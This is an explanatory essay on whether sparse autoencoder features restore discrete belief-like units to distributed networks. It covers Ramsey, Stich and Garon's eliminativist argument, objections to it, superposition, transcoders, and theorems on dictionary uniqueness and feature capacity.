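# Whether sparse dictionary features restore discrete units to distributed neural networks

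## The argument that distributed networks contain no beliefs

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. A training procedure gradually adjusts these strengths until the system gives good outputs on a large stock of examples. Networks trained in this way can now recognise faces, translate between languages and hold conversations. They are also very simplified models of the brain, which is what first drew philosophers to them. People explain one another's behaviour by what they believe and want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of John, who went into the kitchen because he wanted a beer and believed that there was one in the refrigerator. It is not obvious that a system of units and connection strengths contains anything that such an explanation could refer to.

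Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some networks contain no beliefs, because what these networks know is spread so thoroughly over their connections that no part stands for any single belief. They conceded that the discovery of a hidden code of separate units would seriously undermine their argument. That possibility was largely hypothetical for a long time. It is less so now that researchers can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split the activity of the first into thousands or millions of units, many of which respond to something a person can name. Whether these units are the kind of code Ramsey and his co-authors described depends on what a belief would have to be and where in a network one should look for it.

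### Neurons, weights, activations and directions

Engineers call the units neurons, although each is no more than a place that holds one number at a time. Most networks arrange their neurons in layers: an input layer that receives the data, an output layer that holds the answer, and one or more hidden layers in between. The strength of a connection is its weight. A weight can be negative, in which case activity in the sending neuron pushes the receiving one down. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the standard recipe for a neuron's number: take the numbers that arrive from other neurons, multiply each by the weight of its connection, add up the products and apply a simple function to the sum. Many networks also add a constant that belongs to the neuron, its bias. For incoming numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ this comes to

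$$h = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where the $w$s are the weights, $b$ is the bias, and $f$, in the networks of the 1980s, usually squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1.

Training begins with random weights. The usual method, backpropagation, compares the network's output on an example with the desired output and nudges every weight in the direction that would have brought the two closer. After many repetitions training stops, and the weights then stay the same for every input.

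A layer's activation is the list of numbers its neurons hold while it processes one input, and it changes with every input. A layer of four neurons has an activation of four numbers, which one can picture as a point in four-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the four numbers, for instance "first neuron up, second neuron down by the same amount, the other two unchanged". To find out how much of that pattern an activation contains, one multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the pattern (here 1, −1, 0 and 0) and adds up the results. A single neuron is the simplest direction, a pattern with only one nonzero number. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, much of the interest is in the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, which every layer reads from and adds to.

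### Two ways for knowledge to be distributed

Suppose a network had one hidden neuron that was active when, and only when, the input concerned dogs. That would be a local representation, and the training methods of the 1980s did not naturally produce such things. NETtalk, a network that learned in 1987 to pronounce written English, is the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It did not develop one neuron for consonants and another for vowels. Consonants produced one characteristic pattern across all the hidden neurons, and vowels produced another. This is distribution over neurons, and it concerns activations. (A layer can even hold more patterns than it has neurons if the patterns overlap, which researchers call superposition.)

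Knowledge can also be distributed over weights. In *Distributed vs. local representation*, van Gelder notes that the same set of weights in an ordinary layered network represents many associations between inputs and outputs. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, van Gelder considered this sharing essential to distributed representation. On that view, two items are distributed in the strong sense when the same resources represent both, not merely when each is spread out. Such schemes appealed partly because human memory seems to retrieve items by their content. Hinton (1986), writing with McClelland and Rumelhart, pointed out that people can find an item from a partial description (an intelligent actor who is also a politician) even when some of the description is wrong. This is hard to arrange on a conventional computer, which stores each item at its own address.

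A network's knowledge can be distributed across its weights even if its activations are not distributed. For example, every hidden neuron could have one clear meaning while the answer to "do dogs have fur?" depends on several hundred weights, each of which also affects the answers about cats and fish. The difference matters because a person goes on believing that dogs have fur while asleep or thinking about something else. Weights persist in this way, whereas an activation is gone as soon as the next input arrives. So a method that finds discrete units in activations has not yet found them in the weights, where a network stores what it knows, and the argument of 1990 was primarily about the weights.

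### What it would take for there to be no beliefs

Eliminativism about a category of things is the claim that no such things exist. Almost everyone is an eliminativist about witches. People once blamed witches for local calamities, but those explanations were replaced by better ones that did not involve witches. Ramsey and colleagues add examples from science: phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, and caloric, the fluid that was supposed to be heat. The eliminativism at issue here is the claim that beliefs, desires and the other states of everyday psychology do not exist either.

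A theory can be badly wrong about things that do exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that the planets they spoke of did not exist. Scientists still accept that temperature exists after discovering that it is average molecular energy, and that genes exist after discovering their chemistry. Ramsey and colleagues call a change of theory ontologically conservative if the old entities remain in the new theory, perhaps much revised, and ontologically radical if they do not. They admit that they have no general rule for telling the two apart. Whether the new theory contains anything that the old entities could turn out to be is, in their words, "a judgment call". Their argument therefore rests entirely on comparing what common sense takes a belief to be with what certain networks contain, and they conclude that the two are too different for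 one to be the other.

Philosophers call beliefs, desires, hopes and fears propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards something that can be true or false, such as that dogs have fur. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people by their attitudes, and Ramsey and colleagues assume that it is a kind of theory. They think it is committed to the claims that attitudes are functionally discrete, have meanings, and cause other attitudes and, eventually, behaviour. They call this cluster of claims propositional modularity.

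"Functionally discrete" is the hard phrase, and most of the examples explain it. In one, Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else. Forgetting may never be this neat, but the description makes sense, and it would not if beliefs could not come and go one at a time. The claim is weaker than it may sound, because Ramsey and colleagues allow that nobody could have the belief about the keys without many others about cars and refrigerators. They also allow that when Henry is told where the keys are, he may come to believe that they are not in his jacket. He may also fail to, and people do go on searching the bedroom for keys they have long believed to be somewhere else.

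The example of Inspector Clouseau illustrates the causal role of beliefs. He believes that the butler claimed to have spent the evening at the village hotel, and that the hotel is closed for the season. He also believes that the butler claimed to have come back on the morning train, and that the train is out of service. Either pair of beliefs would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. According to common sense, there is a fact about which pair he used, or whether he used both, and he could have used one pair while the other played no part in the inference. Similarly, Alice wanted to send some e-mail and wanted to talk to her research assistant. Each desire was a reason to go to the office, but it is quite possible that only the desire to talk to her assistant caused her to go.

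Meaning matters here because common-sense generalisations about people are stated in terms of what they believe. Someone who believes that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and who then learns that there is snow, will typically come to believe that the train will be late. This generalisation covers everyone who has the belief, however different they are otherwise. Philosophers call "believes that the train will be late" a projectable predicate, meaning that it is fit for use in law-like statements, unlike "is a Tuesday or a teapot".

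Many psychological models fit this picture. In a semantic network of the sort that Collins and Quillian proposed around 1970, each proposition in memory has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts in it. One can delete a single proposition's node without changing anything else, and can tell whether any given search passed through it. Although they are called networks, these models are diagrams of labelled symbols and are not trained by adjusting thousands of unlabelled weights.

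### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues direct the argument only at networks that satisfy three conditions. First, the weights and biases must store information in such a distributed way that one cannot isolate the part that represents a given proposition. Second, the individual hidden neurons must be what Paul Smolensky calls "subsymbolic", meaning that they cannot comfortably be interpreted as symbols. Third, the network's proponents must intend it as a theory of cognition itself, competing with theories like the semantic network, and not as an account of the hardware on which such a theory runs. Without the third condition, the argument would not show that there are no beliefs, just as the physics of a computer chip does not show that there are no spreadsheets.

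The condition on weights and the condition on neurons match the two kinds of distribution above. The paper suggests that they go together, since subsymbolic networks "typically (perhaps always?)" store information in a distributed way. It doesn't prove this, or the converse, that networks which store information in a distributed way are subsymbolic. Someone who showed that a network's hidden layers contain interpretable units would therefore have dealt with the condition on neurons but left the one on weights open.

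To make the contrast concrete, they built a network small enough to print. Network A has 16 input neurons, 4 hidden neurons and 1 output neuron. It has 73 adjustable numbers: 64 weights from the inputs to the hidden neurons, 4 weights from the hidden neurons to the output, and a bias for each of the 5 hidden and output neurons. Each proposition is a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the trait, so "dogs have fur" is 11000011 followed by 00001111. The training set had ten truths, such as that dogs have fur and that fish have gills, and six falsehoods, such as that cats have fins. They trained the network by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for every truth and below 0.1 for every falsehood.

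The trained network plainly stores something about whether dogs have fur, since it answers that question correctly, but no particular part of it stores this information. Many of the weights, biases and hidden neurons contribute to the output for each input, and each of them also contributes to the answers about many other propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a causal role in a given computation, whereas the similar question about Clouseau was supposed to have an answer, even if nobody knew it.

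Network B was trained on the same sixteen propositions as Network A, plus one more, "fish have eggs". In a semantic network, one could point to the addition. Networks A and B, however, differ in many places, and the differences do not correspond to anything one could call the belief that fish have eggs. A sceptical reader might want a control, because training starts from random weights and two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions could also differ throughout. Comparing A with B does not separate the effect of the extra proposition from the effect of new starting weights.

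Ramsey and colleagues use the same pair of networks for a further argument, which they credit to Jerry Fodor. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would endlessly many others trained on slightly more or fewer propositions. Common sense puts everyone who believes that dogs have fur into one class and expects them to behave alike in certain ways. But Ramsey and colleagues argue that these networks, described in terms of weights, biases and neurons, have nothing in common that could figure in a law. They call the networks "a chaotically disjunctive set". This seems to be the most vulnerable part of the case, because it depends on which terms are allowed in the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Laakso and Cottrell later compared networks of quite different structure, all trained on the same task, and found that their activation patterns were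 strongly similar by a suitable measure. Those networks therefore had something in common that a list of their weights would not show.

The printed table of codes gives some reason for caution about what Network A, with only 73 parameters, can show about memory. In the training set, every trait that dogs or cats have has a code with at least four ones, while the traits they lack have codes with two. For fish, the pattern is reversed. One rule therefore covers all sixteen cases: if the animal is a dog or a cat, answer "true" when the trait's code has four or more ones, and if it is a fish, answer "true" when the code has fewer. The rule also works for "fish have eggs", whose trait code has three ones. Ramsey and colleagues do not mention this rule, and Network A may not have learned exactly this one. But a network that had learned it would have no part for "dogs have fur" because it would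 not be storing sixteen separate facts. The example shows that a network can answer questions about propositions without a separate record of each. It is weak evidence about networks that must store a great many unrelated facts, where no such short cut is available.

The paper calls its networks "tiny toys" and replies to critics who doubted that such networks could be serious models of memory. Some critics complained that the networks cannot go beyond what they have been taught. Network A did, since it had not been trained on "cats have legs" or "cats have scales" but accepted the first and rejected the second, though the rule just given would do the same. Others, including Daniel Dennett, objected that the models would not scale up to thousands of propositions. This now looks wrong about networks in general. The language models that Millière and Buckner survey learn from trillions of words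 and match or exceed people on examinations in graduate-level science. A stronger objection is that Henry will remember where the keys are if someone simply tells him, whereas a network like A needs retraining.

The main reply to all these complaints is that the thesis is conditional. Ramsey and colleagues claim that if models of this kind are right about human memory, then eliminativism about the attitudes is right too. They do not argue that the models are right, and in 1990 they thought it was too early to tell. If the models are wrong, the conditional is still true, and Ramsey and colleagues "win by default". They also foresaw that people would use the conditional in both directions. An admirer of these networks could conclude that there are no beliefs, while someone who finds that absurd could conclude that the mind is not such a network. They expected Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known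 critics of neural network models of thought, to welcome the claim because it could be used against such models.

The argument needs one fewer assumption when it is about a language model rather than a person. One can ask whether the network has parts that would qualify as beliefs without assuming that the network is a good theory of the human mind. The answer would apply to the model, and to people only if they turned out to be built along similar lines.

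### From no separate part to no belief

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets the argument out in four steps, which in slightly different words are these:

1. The network has no discrete parts that one could interpret as representing single propositions.
2. So no representation of a single proposition does any causal work when the network computes an answer.
3. Folk psychology, however, is committed to the view that particular beliefs do causal work on particular occasions.
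4. So if networks like this are the best account of how people think, folk psychology is false.

Egan accepts that step 1 is true of many networks but denies that step 2 follows. It would follow only if a representation had to be a separate part to cause anything, and Ramsey and colleagues do not argue for that. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Molecular geneticists treat the gene as one thing with one distinctive effect. The structure that realises it may look to a biochemist like an arbitrary complex with no distinctive role, but nobody infers that the gene does nothing. Similarly, a belief could be discrete in folk psychology's terms even if network theory describes it as spread across the network.

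This is a good objection if folk psychology and the network are theories at different levels, like genetics and biochemistry. The condition that the network be a theory of cognition, and not of its implementation, seems designed to prevent that reading. Ramsey and colleagues want the two to be rival explanations of the same thing, as the caloric and molecular theories of heat were. But a network can compete with a semantic network model of memory without competing with common sense. Egan holds that common sense includes no claims about how beliefs are realised, and if so, the network is not its rival. Even then, something must make it true that Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel and not on his belief about the train. If nothing in the network differs between the two cases, placing the theories at different levels does not explain what does.

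Step 4 also falls slightly short of eliminativism. A false theory can be about real things, as the planets show, so Ramsey and colleagues need their further judgement that the mismatch is too great for beliefs to have been distributed states all along. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, critics such as Dennett and John Heil challenge the argument on this point, because they think folk psychology requires much less explicit, discrete inner structure than the argument supposes. If they are right, the search for discrete units matters less, since the existence of beliefs would not depend on its success.

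### The hidden code

The objection most relevant to later research is that the network might contain separate representations that a casual look would miss. Critics put this to Ramsey and colleagues using the example of a computer running a word processor. The computer may scatter the pieces of one sentence over many memory addresses with complicated links between them, so that someone with a complete printout of the memory would struggle to find it. The sentence is still stored as a discrete item, and a person who knew enough could erase it by changing the right addresses without affecting any other sentence. Perhaps a trained network stores its representations in a similar way.

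Ramsey and colleagues admit that they have no argument that comes close to ruling out a hidden code, and that if somebody found one, their own argument would be "seriously undermined". But they add that critics must show that such a code is likely, not merely possible.

This was a fair way to divide the labour in 1990, but it weakens an earlier claim. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had written flatly that no distinct part of Network A represents any particular proposition. After the concession, this reads more like a report that nobody had seen such a part. Since the network's weights are hard to interpret by eye, that is only modest evidence that no such part exists.

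The code could be scattered and still consist of discrete units. The sentence in the computer may be stored in fifty places, but it is discrete because one can remove it without touching the rest. So a direction across thousands of neurons could also be a discrete unit, unless it shares resources with other items in such a way that nobody can change one without changing others. Egan cites work by Forster and Saidel on a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, so representations can be both distributed and discrete in at least one case.

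The concession is also specifically about a "functionally discrete system of propositional encoding". A network can have one unit that stands for dogs and another that stands for fur without having any structure that stands for dogs having fur. Someone could therefore find many discrete units in a network without finding what Ramsey and colleagues said would undermine their argument.

### Five tests for a belief

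A discovery might answer part of the argument but not the rest, so this reference divides the argument's requirements into five tests. Ramsey and colleagues do not list these tests, but each is based on a passage in their paper.

- Separate storage: it must be possible to gain or lose the state while the others stay as they are. This is the test from Henry's keys. Egan thinks that it needs loosening, because someone who forgets having unplugged the phone has also forgotten having unplugged something, and on the ordinary way of counting that is a different belief. A fair version would allow close logical relatives to come and go together.
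- Propositional content: the state must stand for something that can be true or false. "Dogs" is neither.
- Selective causation: the state must be able to do causal work on one occasion and lie idle on another, even when it is relevant on both. Clouseau and Alice supply the test.
- Persistence when unused: the state must last through the times when nothing calls on it. Most people who believe that kangaroos are marsupials have believed it for years and hardly ever thought of it, which is one reason why Ramsey and colleagues refuse to identify beliefs with passing activation patterns, though they also reject lasting dispositions to produce such patterns, for want of selective causation.
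- A shared kind: different believers in the same proposition must have something in common that a scientific generalisation could use.

A unit can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a direction in the residual stream is strongly present whenever a text is about dogs, and removing it stops the model from talking about dogs and does little else. That would be good evidence of selective causation. It would not be evidence of persistence, because the direction is present in an activation only while the model reads the text, and the direction would fail on content, because dogs are a topic and not a claim. If the same direction turned up in separately trained networks, it could reasonably be called a shared kind, but a kind of concept rather than belief. Conversely, suppose an engineer could change a few weights so that a model lost the information that dogs have fur and nothing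 else changed. That would be evidence of separate storage and persistence even if no neuron or direction in the model had any recognisable meaning.

The failures would also differ in severity. If nothing in a network ever played the causal role of the belief that dogs have fur, the word "belief" would have little left to refer to. It would be less serious if the only failure were that different believers' states did not form a shared kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* compares such cases to weeds. Botany has no use for the category because it cuts across the real kinds of plant, but weeds still exist. Likewise, each believer could have an inner state that was the belief that dogs have fur, even though psychology might be unable to generalise over those states.

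There is also no agreed standard for how far a state can fall short of the common-sense picture before we should conclude that it is not a belief, rather than that common sense was mistaken about beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues left this to judgement in 1990. Stich later came to think that nobody could give a principled answer, and he stopped supporting eliminativism partly for that reason. He noted that those who defend the reality of beliefs are in no better position.

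## How a sparse dictionary is computed and when it should find real units

The hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues could not rule out would have to consist of discrete units that nobody can find by examining neurons one at a time. Two hypotheses about trained networks together describe such a code. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature a network uses has its own direction in a layer's activation space. Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer holds more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

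### Features as directions

Suppose a layer uses $m$ features with directions $\mathbf{a}_1, \dots, \mathbf{a}_m$, and that on some input these features are present with strengths $s_1, \dots, s_m$. If the linear representation hypothesis is right, the layer's activation on that input is

$$\mathbf{h} = s_1\mathbf{a}_1 + s_2\mathbf{a}_2 + \dots + s_m\mathbf{a}_m$$

where each bold letter stands for a list of numbers, one per neuron. Only this last step has to be simple. Whether a text is about dogs is a complicated function of its letters, and a network may need many layers to work it out. The hypothesis is that the network then records the result by adding in a fixed pattern, more strongly the more the text is about dogs.

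*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason to expect networks to store features as directions. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, whereas reading a feature stored in some other way would take several layers. This suggests that directions are common, but it doesn't imply that every feature is one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models that represent the days of the week on a circle in a plane, which no single direction captures, although researchers disagree about what produces the circle.

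A feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues settled, without much confidence, on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They rejected "any function of the input" because cat and car seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not, and "anything a person can understand" because a network that predicts protein shapes might use chemistry that nobody has described yet. Under the definition they chose, the features of a real network depend on what a larger, imaginary network would do, so one usually cannot check directly whether a given direction is a feature.

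### Superposition

A layer with $n$ neurons can have at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another. When features lie along such directions, reading one with a dot product (the multiply-and-add sum introduced earlier) picks up nothing from the others. If the angles only have to be close to right angles, the number of available directions grows exponentially with $n$, but each reading also picks up a little of every other feature that is present. This interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

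An experiment with a very small network and invented features tested whether training would produce such an arrangement. Each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list by using the same weights in reverse, adding a bias and replacing negative results with zero (a ReLU). Errors on some features counted more than errors on others. With five features and two hidden numbers, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored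 more features than it had hidden numbers.

The opposite pairs show why the ReLU matters. If two features point in opposite directions and only one is present, the other gets a negative reading, which the ReLU correctly sets to zero. Errors occur only when both are present. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for two features that are each independently present at strength 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise absent. Storing one and ignoring the other gives an average squared error of $p$, while storing both gives $2p^2$. If each feature is present 5% of the time, these errors are 0.05 and 0.005.

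Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A neuron that responds to unrelated things is also not good evidence for superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Researchers disagree about whether superposition explains the mixed neurons in language models.

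### Three features in a plane

Three features in a layer of two neurons are the smallest case that shows most of what can go right and wrong. Give the features directions of length one, 120 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf{a}_1 = (0,\ 1), \qquad \mathbf{a}_2 = \left(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},\ -\tfrac12\right), \qquad \mathbf{a}_3 = \left(-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},\ -\tfrac12\right)$$

One neuron responds to two of the features and the other to all three, so neither represents a single feature. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others. The readout for a feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, set to zero if negative.

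| Strengths actually present | Dot products | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, −0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

A single feature is recovered exactly, whatever its strength, while two equally strong features are recovered at half strength and three cancel out. In the last row, an example from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two of three unequal features vanish.

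When two features are present, the failure comes only from the method of reading. The activation $\mathbf{a}_1 + \mathbf{a}_2$ is the point $(\sqrt3/2,\ 1/2)$, and no other combination of one or two features produces it. Someone who knew the directions, and knew that at most two features are ever present, could solve for the strengths and get 1 and 1. When all three features are present at the same strength, the activation is zero, the same as when none is present, so no method of reading can distinguish the two cases.

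As long as few features are present at once, this is the kind of code the critics of 1990 had in mind. The features are distributed even in van Gelder's strong sense, since they share both neurons. Yet subtracting $\mathbf{a}_1$ from the activation $\mathbf{a}_1 + \mathbf{a}_2$ leaves exactly $\mathbf{a}_2$, much as erasing one sentence from a computer's memory leaves the next one intact. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) suggests that the traditional term covers two different ideas, composition and superposition. Superposition is a form of distribution that allows discrete parts, at least for activations, whereas the argument from Network A presupposes that distribution rules them out.

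### The sparse autoencoder

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates them from a large sample of activations. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a much longer list of latents, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$\mathbf{z} = f(U\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = D\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{c}$$

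Each row of $U$ is a pattern to look for, and the matching column of $D$ is the pattern to add back if the encoder finds it. The columns of $D$, each of length one, make up the dictionary. The function $f$ sets negative numbers to zero, $\mathbf{b}$ holds one bias for each latent, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant offset. In the three-direction example, a perfect dictionary would have $\mathbf{a}_1$, $\mathbf{a}_2$ and $\mathbf{a}_3$ as its columns.

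The original training recipe minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots)$$

averaged over many activations. The squared difference rewards accuracy. The sum, known as the L1 penalty, makes every bit of latent activity cost something, and the researcher chooses how much by setting $\lambda$. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but the count changes in jumps, and backpropagation needs a slope to follow.

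The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that should be active. Suppose that one latent has exactly the right direction and that the feature is present at strength $t$. The loss $(t - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is then smallest at $z = t - \lambda/2$ rather than at $z = t$, so every feature is reconstructed a little too weakly, and features weaker than $\lambda/2$ are not reconstructed at all. TopK, the best-known alternative, drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the level of sparsity directly, but a simple sentence then gets as many active latents as a complicated one, and whether a latent is active depends on how strong the others are. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and leaves values above it unchanged.

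Training goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a place in the network, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Run the network on a large stock of text and record the activations there. The network's own weights do not change at any point.
2. Choose the number of latents and the level of sparsity. Start from random decoder directions and, in one common recipe, give the encoder the same directions.
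3. Take a batch of activations, compute the latents, rebuild the activations and measure the loss.
4. Use backpropagation to adjust the encoder and the decoder, keeping the decoder columns at length one.
5. Revive dead latents, which have stopped responding to anything and so have little chance to learn. One method trains them on whatever the active latents failed to rebuild. Shi and colleagues report that without such measures up to 90% of the latents in very wide dictionaries die, against 7% with them in a dictionary of 16 million.
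6. Repeat until the loss stops falling, then look at the inputs on which each latent is most active and try to give it a meaning.

This procedure doesn't specify any topics, such as dogs or French, in advance. Labels are added only at the last step, so any meaning the latents have doesn't come from the person who trained the dictionary. The researcher does choose how many latents there are and how many can be active at once. For example, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, worked with models that turn a whole text into one list of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They trained TopK dictionaries on 90 million texts, with 512 to 131,072 latents, of which 32 to 128 could be active at once.

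The encoder and decoder directions for the same latent often differ, which has caused some confusion about the feature's "true" direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, argue that there is no need to choose, because a feature can have one direction for writing and another for reading. Suppose "cat" adds the pattern (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). Reading "cat" without picking up "happy" requires the pattern (1, −1), whose dot product with (1, 1) is zero. The reading and writing directions can even be almost at right angles, though not if both patterns must have a length close to one.

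### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation but not what the network does with it. Much of a transformer's computation happens in layers of neurons called feed-forward blocks. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but its encoder takes the input to one of these blocks and its decoder has to reproduce the block's output. The dictionary therefore replaces a step of the computation.

This makes connections between latents easier to follow. Suppose latent $i$ in one layer writes the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and latent $j$ in a later layer reads the direction $\mathbf{u}_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

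$$z_i \times (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_j)$$

Here $z_i$ changes with the input but the dot product does not, so one can compute it once from the transcoders' weights. SAEs have no such fixed number, because the path from one latent to the next runs through the block's own neurons, whose effect depends on the input.

These weights belong to the transcoders, however, so they are evidence about the network only to the extent that the transcoders imitate it well. The calculation also treats attention, which moves information between words in a transformer, as given. Evidence on how well transcoders imitate the network is mixed. Shi and colleagues cite one team that found transcoders at least as good as SAEs in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, and another that found them worse in all six layers it compared. Unequal effort in tuning the two methods may explain the disagreement.

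### When there is only one answer

A sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary whether or not the network has features, so it matters whether a quite different dictionary could have described the activations just as well.

In the three-direction example, this depends on how many features occur together. If only one is ever present, the activations lie on three spokes, and anyone who plotted them could read off the directions. If any two may be present, the activations fill the whole plane. Three spokes turned by ten degrees would then also rebuild every activation perfectly from at most two latents. Somebody who already knew the true directions could still recover the strengths, but the set of possible activations would no longer reveal the directions. (How often each activation occurs might still give a clue.)

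Peng and colleagues prove that there is only one answer under three conditions:

- Every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ feature directions, with no strength below zero.
- No combination of up to $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling out.
- The features occur in rich combinations: every set of $K$ features turns up together somewhere, at varied strengths.

The second condition involves $2K$ because, if two different sets of $K$ features gave the same activation, subtracting one weighted sum from the other would give a weighted sum of up to $2K$ directions that equals zero. The three directions in the plane meet this condition when $K$ is 1 but not when $K$ is 2.

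Under these conditions, no rival dictionary that reproduces every activation can use fewer than $K$ active units per input. A rival with fewer units in total must sometimes use at least $2K$. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might save effort with the single word "sidewalktree". But trees and sidewalks also occur apart, and to describe a tree alone, they would also need a word for "no sidewalk". They would have been better off with "sidewalk" and "tree".

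The features of a language model probably violate the third condition. No stock of text contains every combination of a million topics, and some features never come apart. If two features always occur together at proportional strengths, nothing can separate them. A more common problem is that one feature implies another. Every text about poodles is a text about dogs. Suppose that a dog text adds $\mathbf{a}_{\text{dog}}$ and that a poodle text adds $\mathbf{a}_{\text{poodle}}$ on top of it. For any positive number $c$,

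$$s_{\text{dog}}\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{dog}} + s_{\text{poodle}}\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{poodle}} = (s_{\text{dog}} + c\,s_{\text{poodle}})\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{dog}} + s_{\text{poodle}}\,(\mathbf{a}_{\text{poodle}} - c\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{dog}})$$

so a whole family of "poodle" directions fits the activations equally well. Each version is active on the same texts, which means that the activations may settle when the poodle feature is present even though they do not settle its direction. Worse, a dictionary that has to economise on active latents may use a single "poodle" latent that already includes the dog part, and its "dog" latent then stays silent on poodles.

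Real dictionaries are also approximate, and probably too small to hold every feature. Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case. Its conditions include that any two features sometimes occur without each other, that the dictionary has the right sparsity, and that its loss is not too far from the best possible. A feature is then guaranteed to appear in the dictionary if its frequency exceeds the combined frequency of all the features that do not fit by some constant factor. If the frequency of features falls off with the square of their rank, the theorem guarantees only on the order of the thousand most common features for a dictionary of a million latents. This bound is probably loose, since a much larger share of the features appeared in Peng and colleagues' simulations. Still, the guarantee covers the most common features first, and many beliefs concern things that rarely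 come up. If the model has a feature specifically for kangaroos being marsupials, it would be among the last covered.

These results concern the best sparse dictionary, however one computes the latents. An SAE has to compute them in one step, with a weighted sum and a threshold, and the table above shows how this can fail. Cui and colleagues analyse a simple SAE that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding and has no sparsity penalty. In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions. The SAE computes their strengths as 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The weakest feature therefore gets the highest value, even though every direction in the dictionary is correct.

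They prove that such an SAE recovers the features fully when the features are so sparse that two are almost never present together, provided the directions interfere only negatively. The solution is unique if the dictionary also has exactly as many latents as there are features. With a fourth latent in the plane, for example, four latents pointing left, right, up and down also reconstruct every activation on the three spokes without error, and without a sparsity penalty the loss does not penalise this solution. A penalty or a small $k$ would favour the true directions, but the result then depends on choosing the right level of sparsity without knowing the number of features. In practice, dictionaries that differ only in their random initialisation learn partly different latents.

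### How many features fit

If a layer had room for only a few more features than neurons, there would be little point in looking for millions. Garg and colleagues calculate how much room there is. They separate two claims that the linear representation hypothesis tends to run together, namely that the activation is a sum of feature directions and that a single dot product is enough to read each feature. Suppose there are $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are present at once. If any method of reading is allowed, older results from signal processing show that a number of neurons on the order of

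$$k \log(m/k)$$

is enough. If each reading has to be a dot product, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ neurons is enough, and that one cannot do much better, since the number must be at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the dot product does not lower this requirement in any important way.

If no two directions overlap by more than $\mu$, and no feature is stronger than 1, then $k$ features together disturb any reading by at most $k\mu$. Setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ therefore keeps the disturbance within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and randomly chosen directions for $m$ features achieve this with about $4\log(m)/\mu^2$ neurons. This sufficient number grows with the square of the number of features present at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. With a million features, ten present at once and a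 tolerance of one half (just enough to tell present from absent), about 22,000 neurons are enough. A billion features would need about 33,000, while a million features with twenty present at once would need about 88,000.

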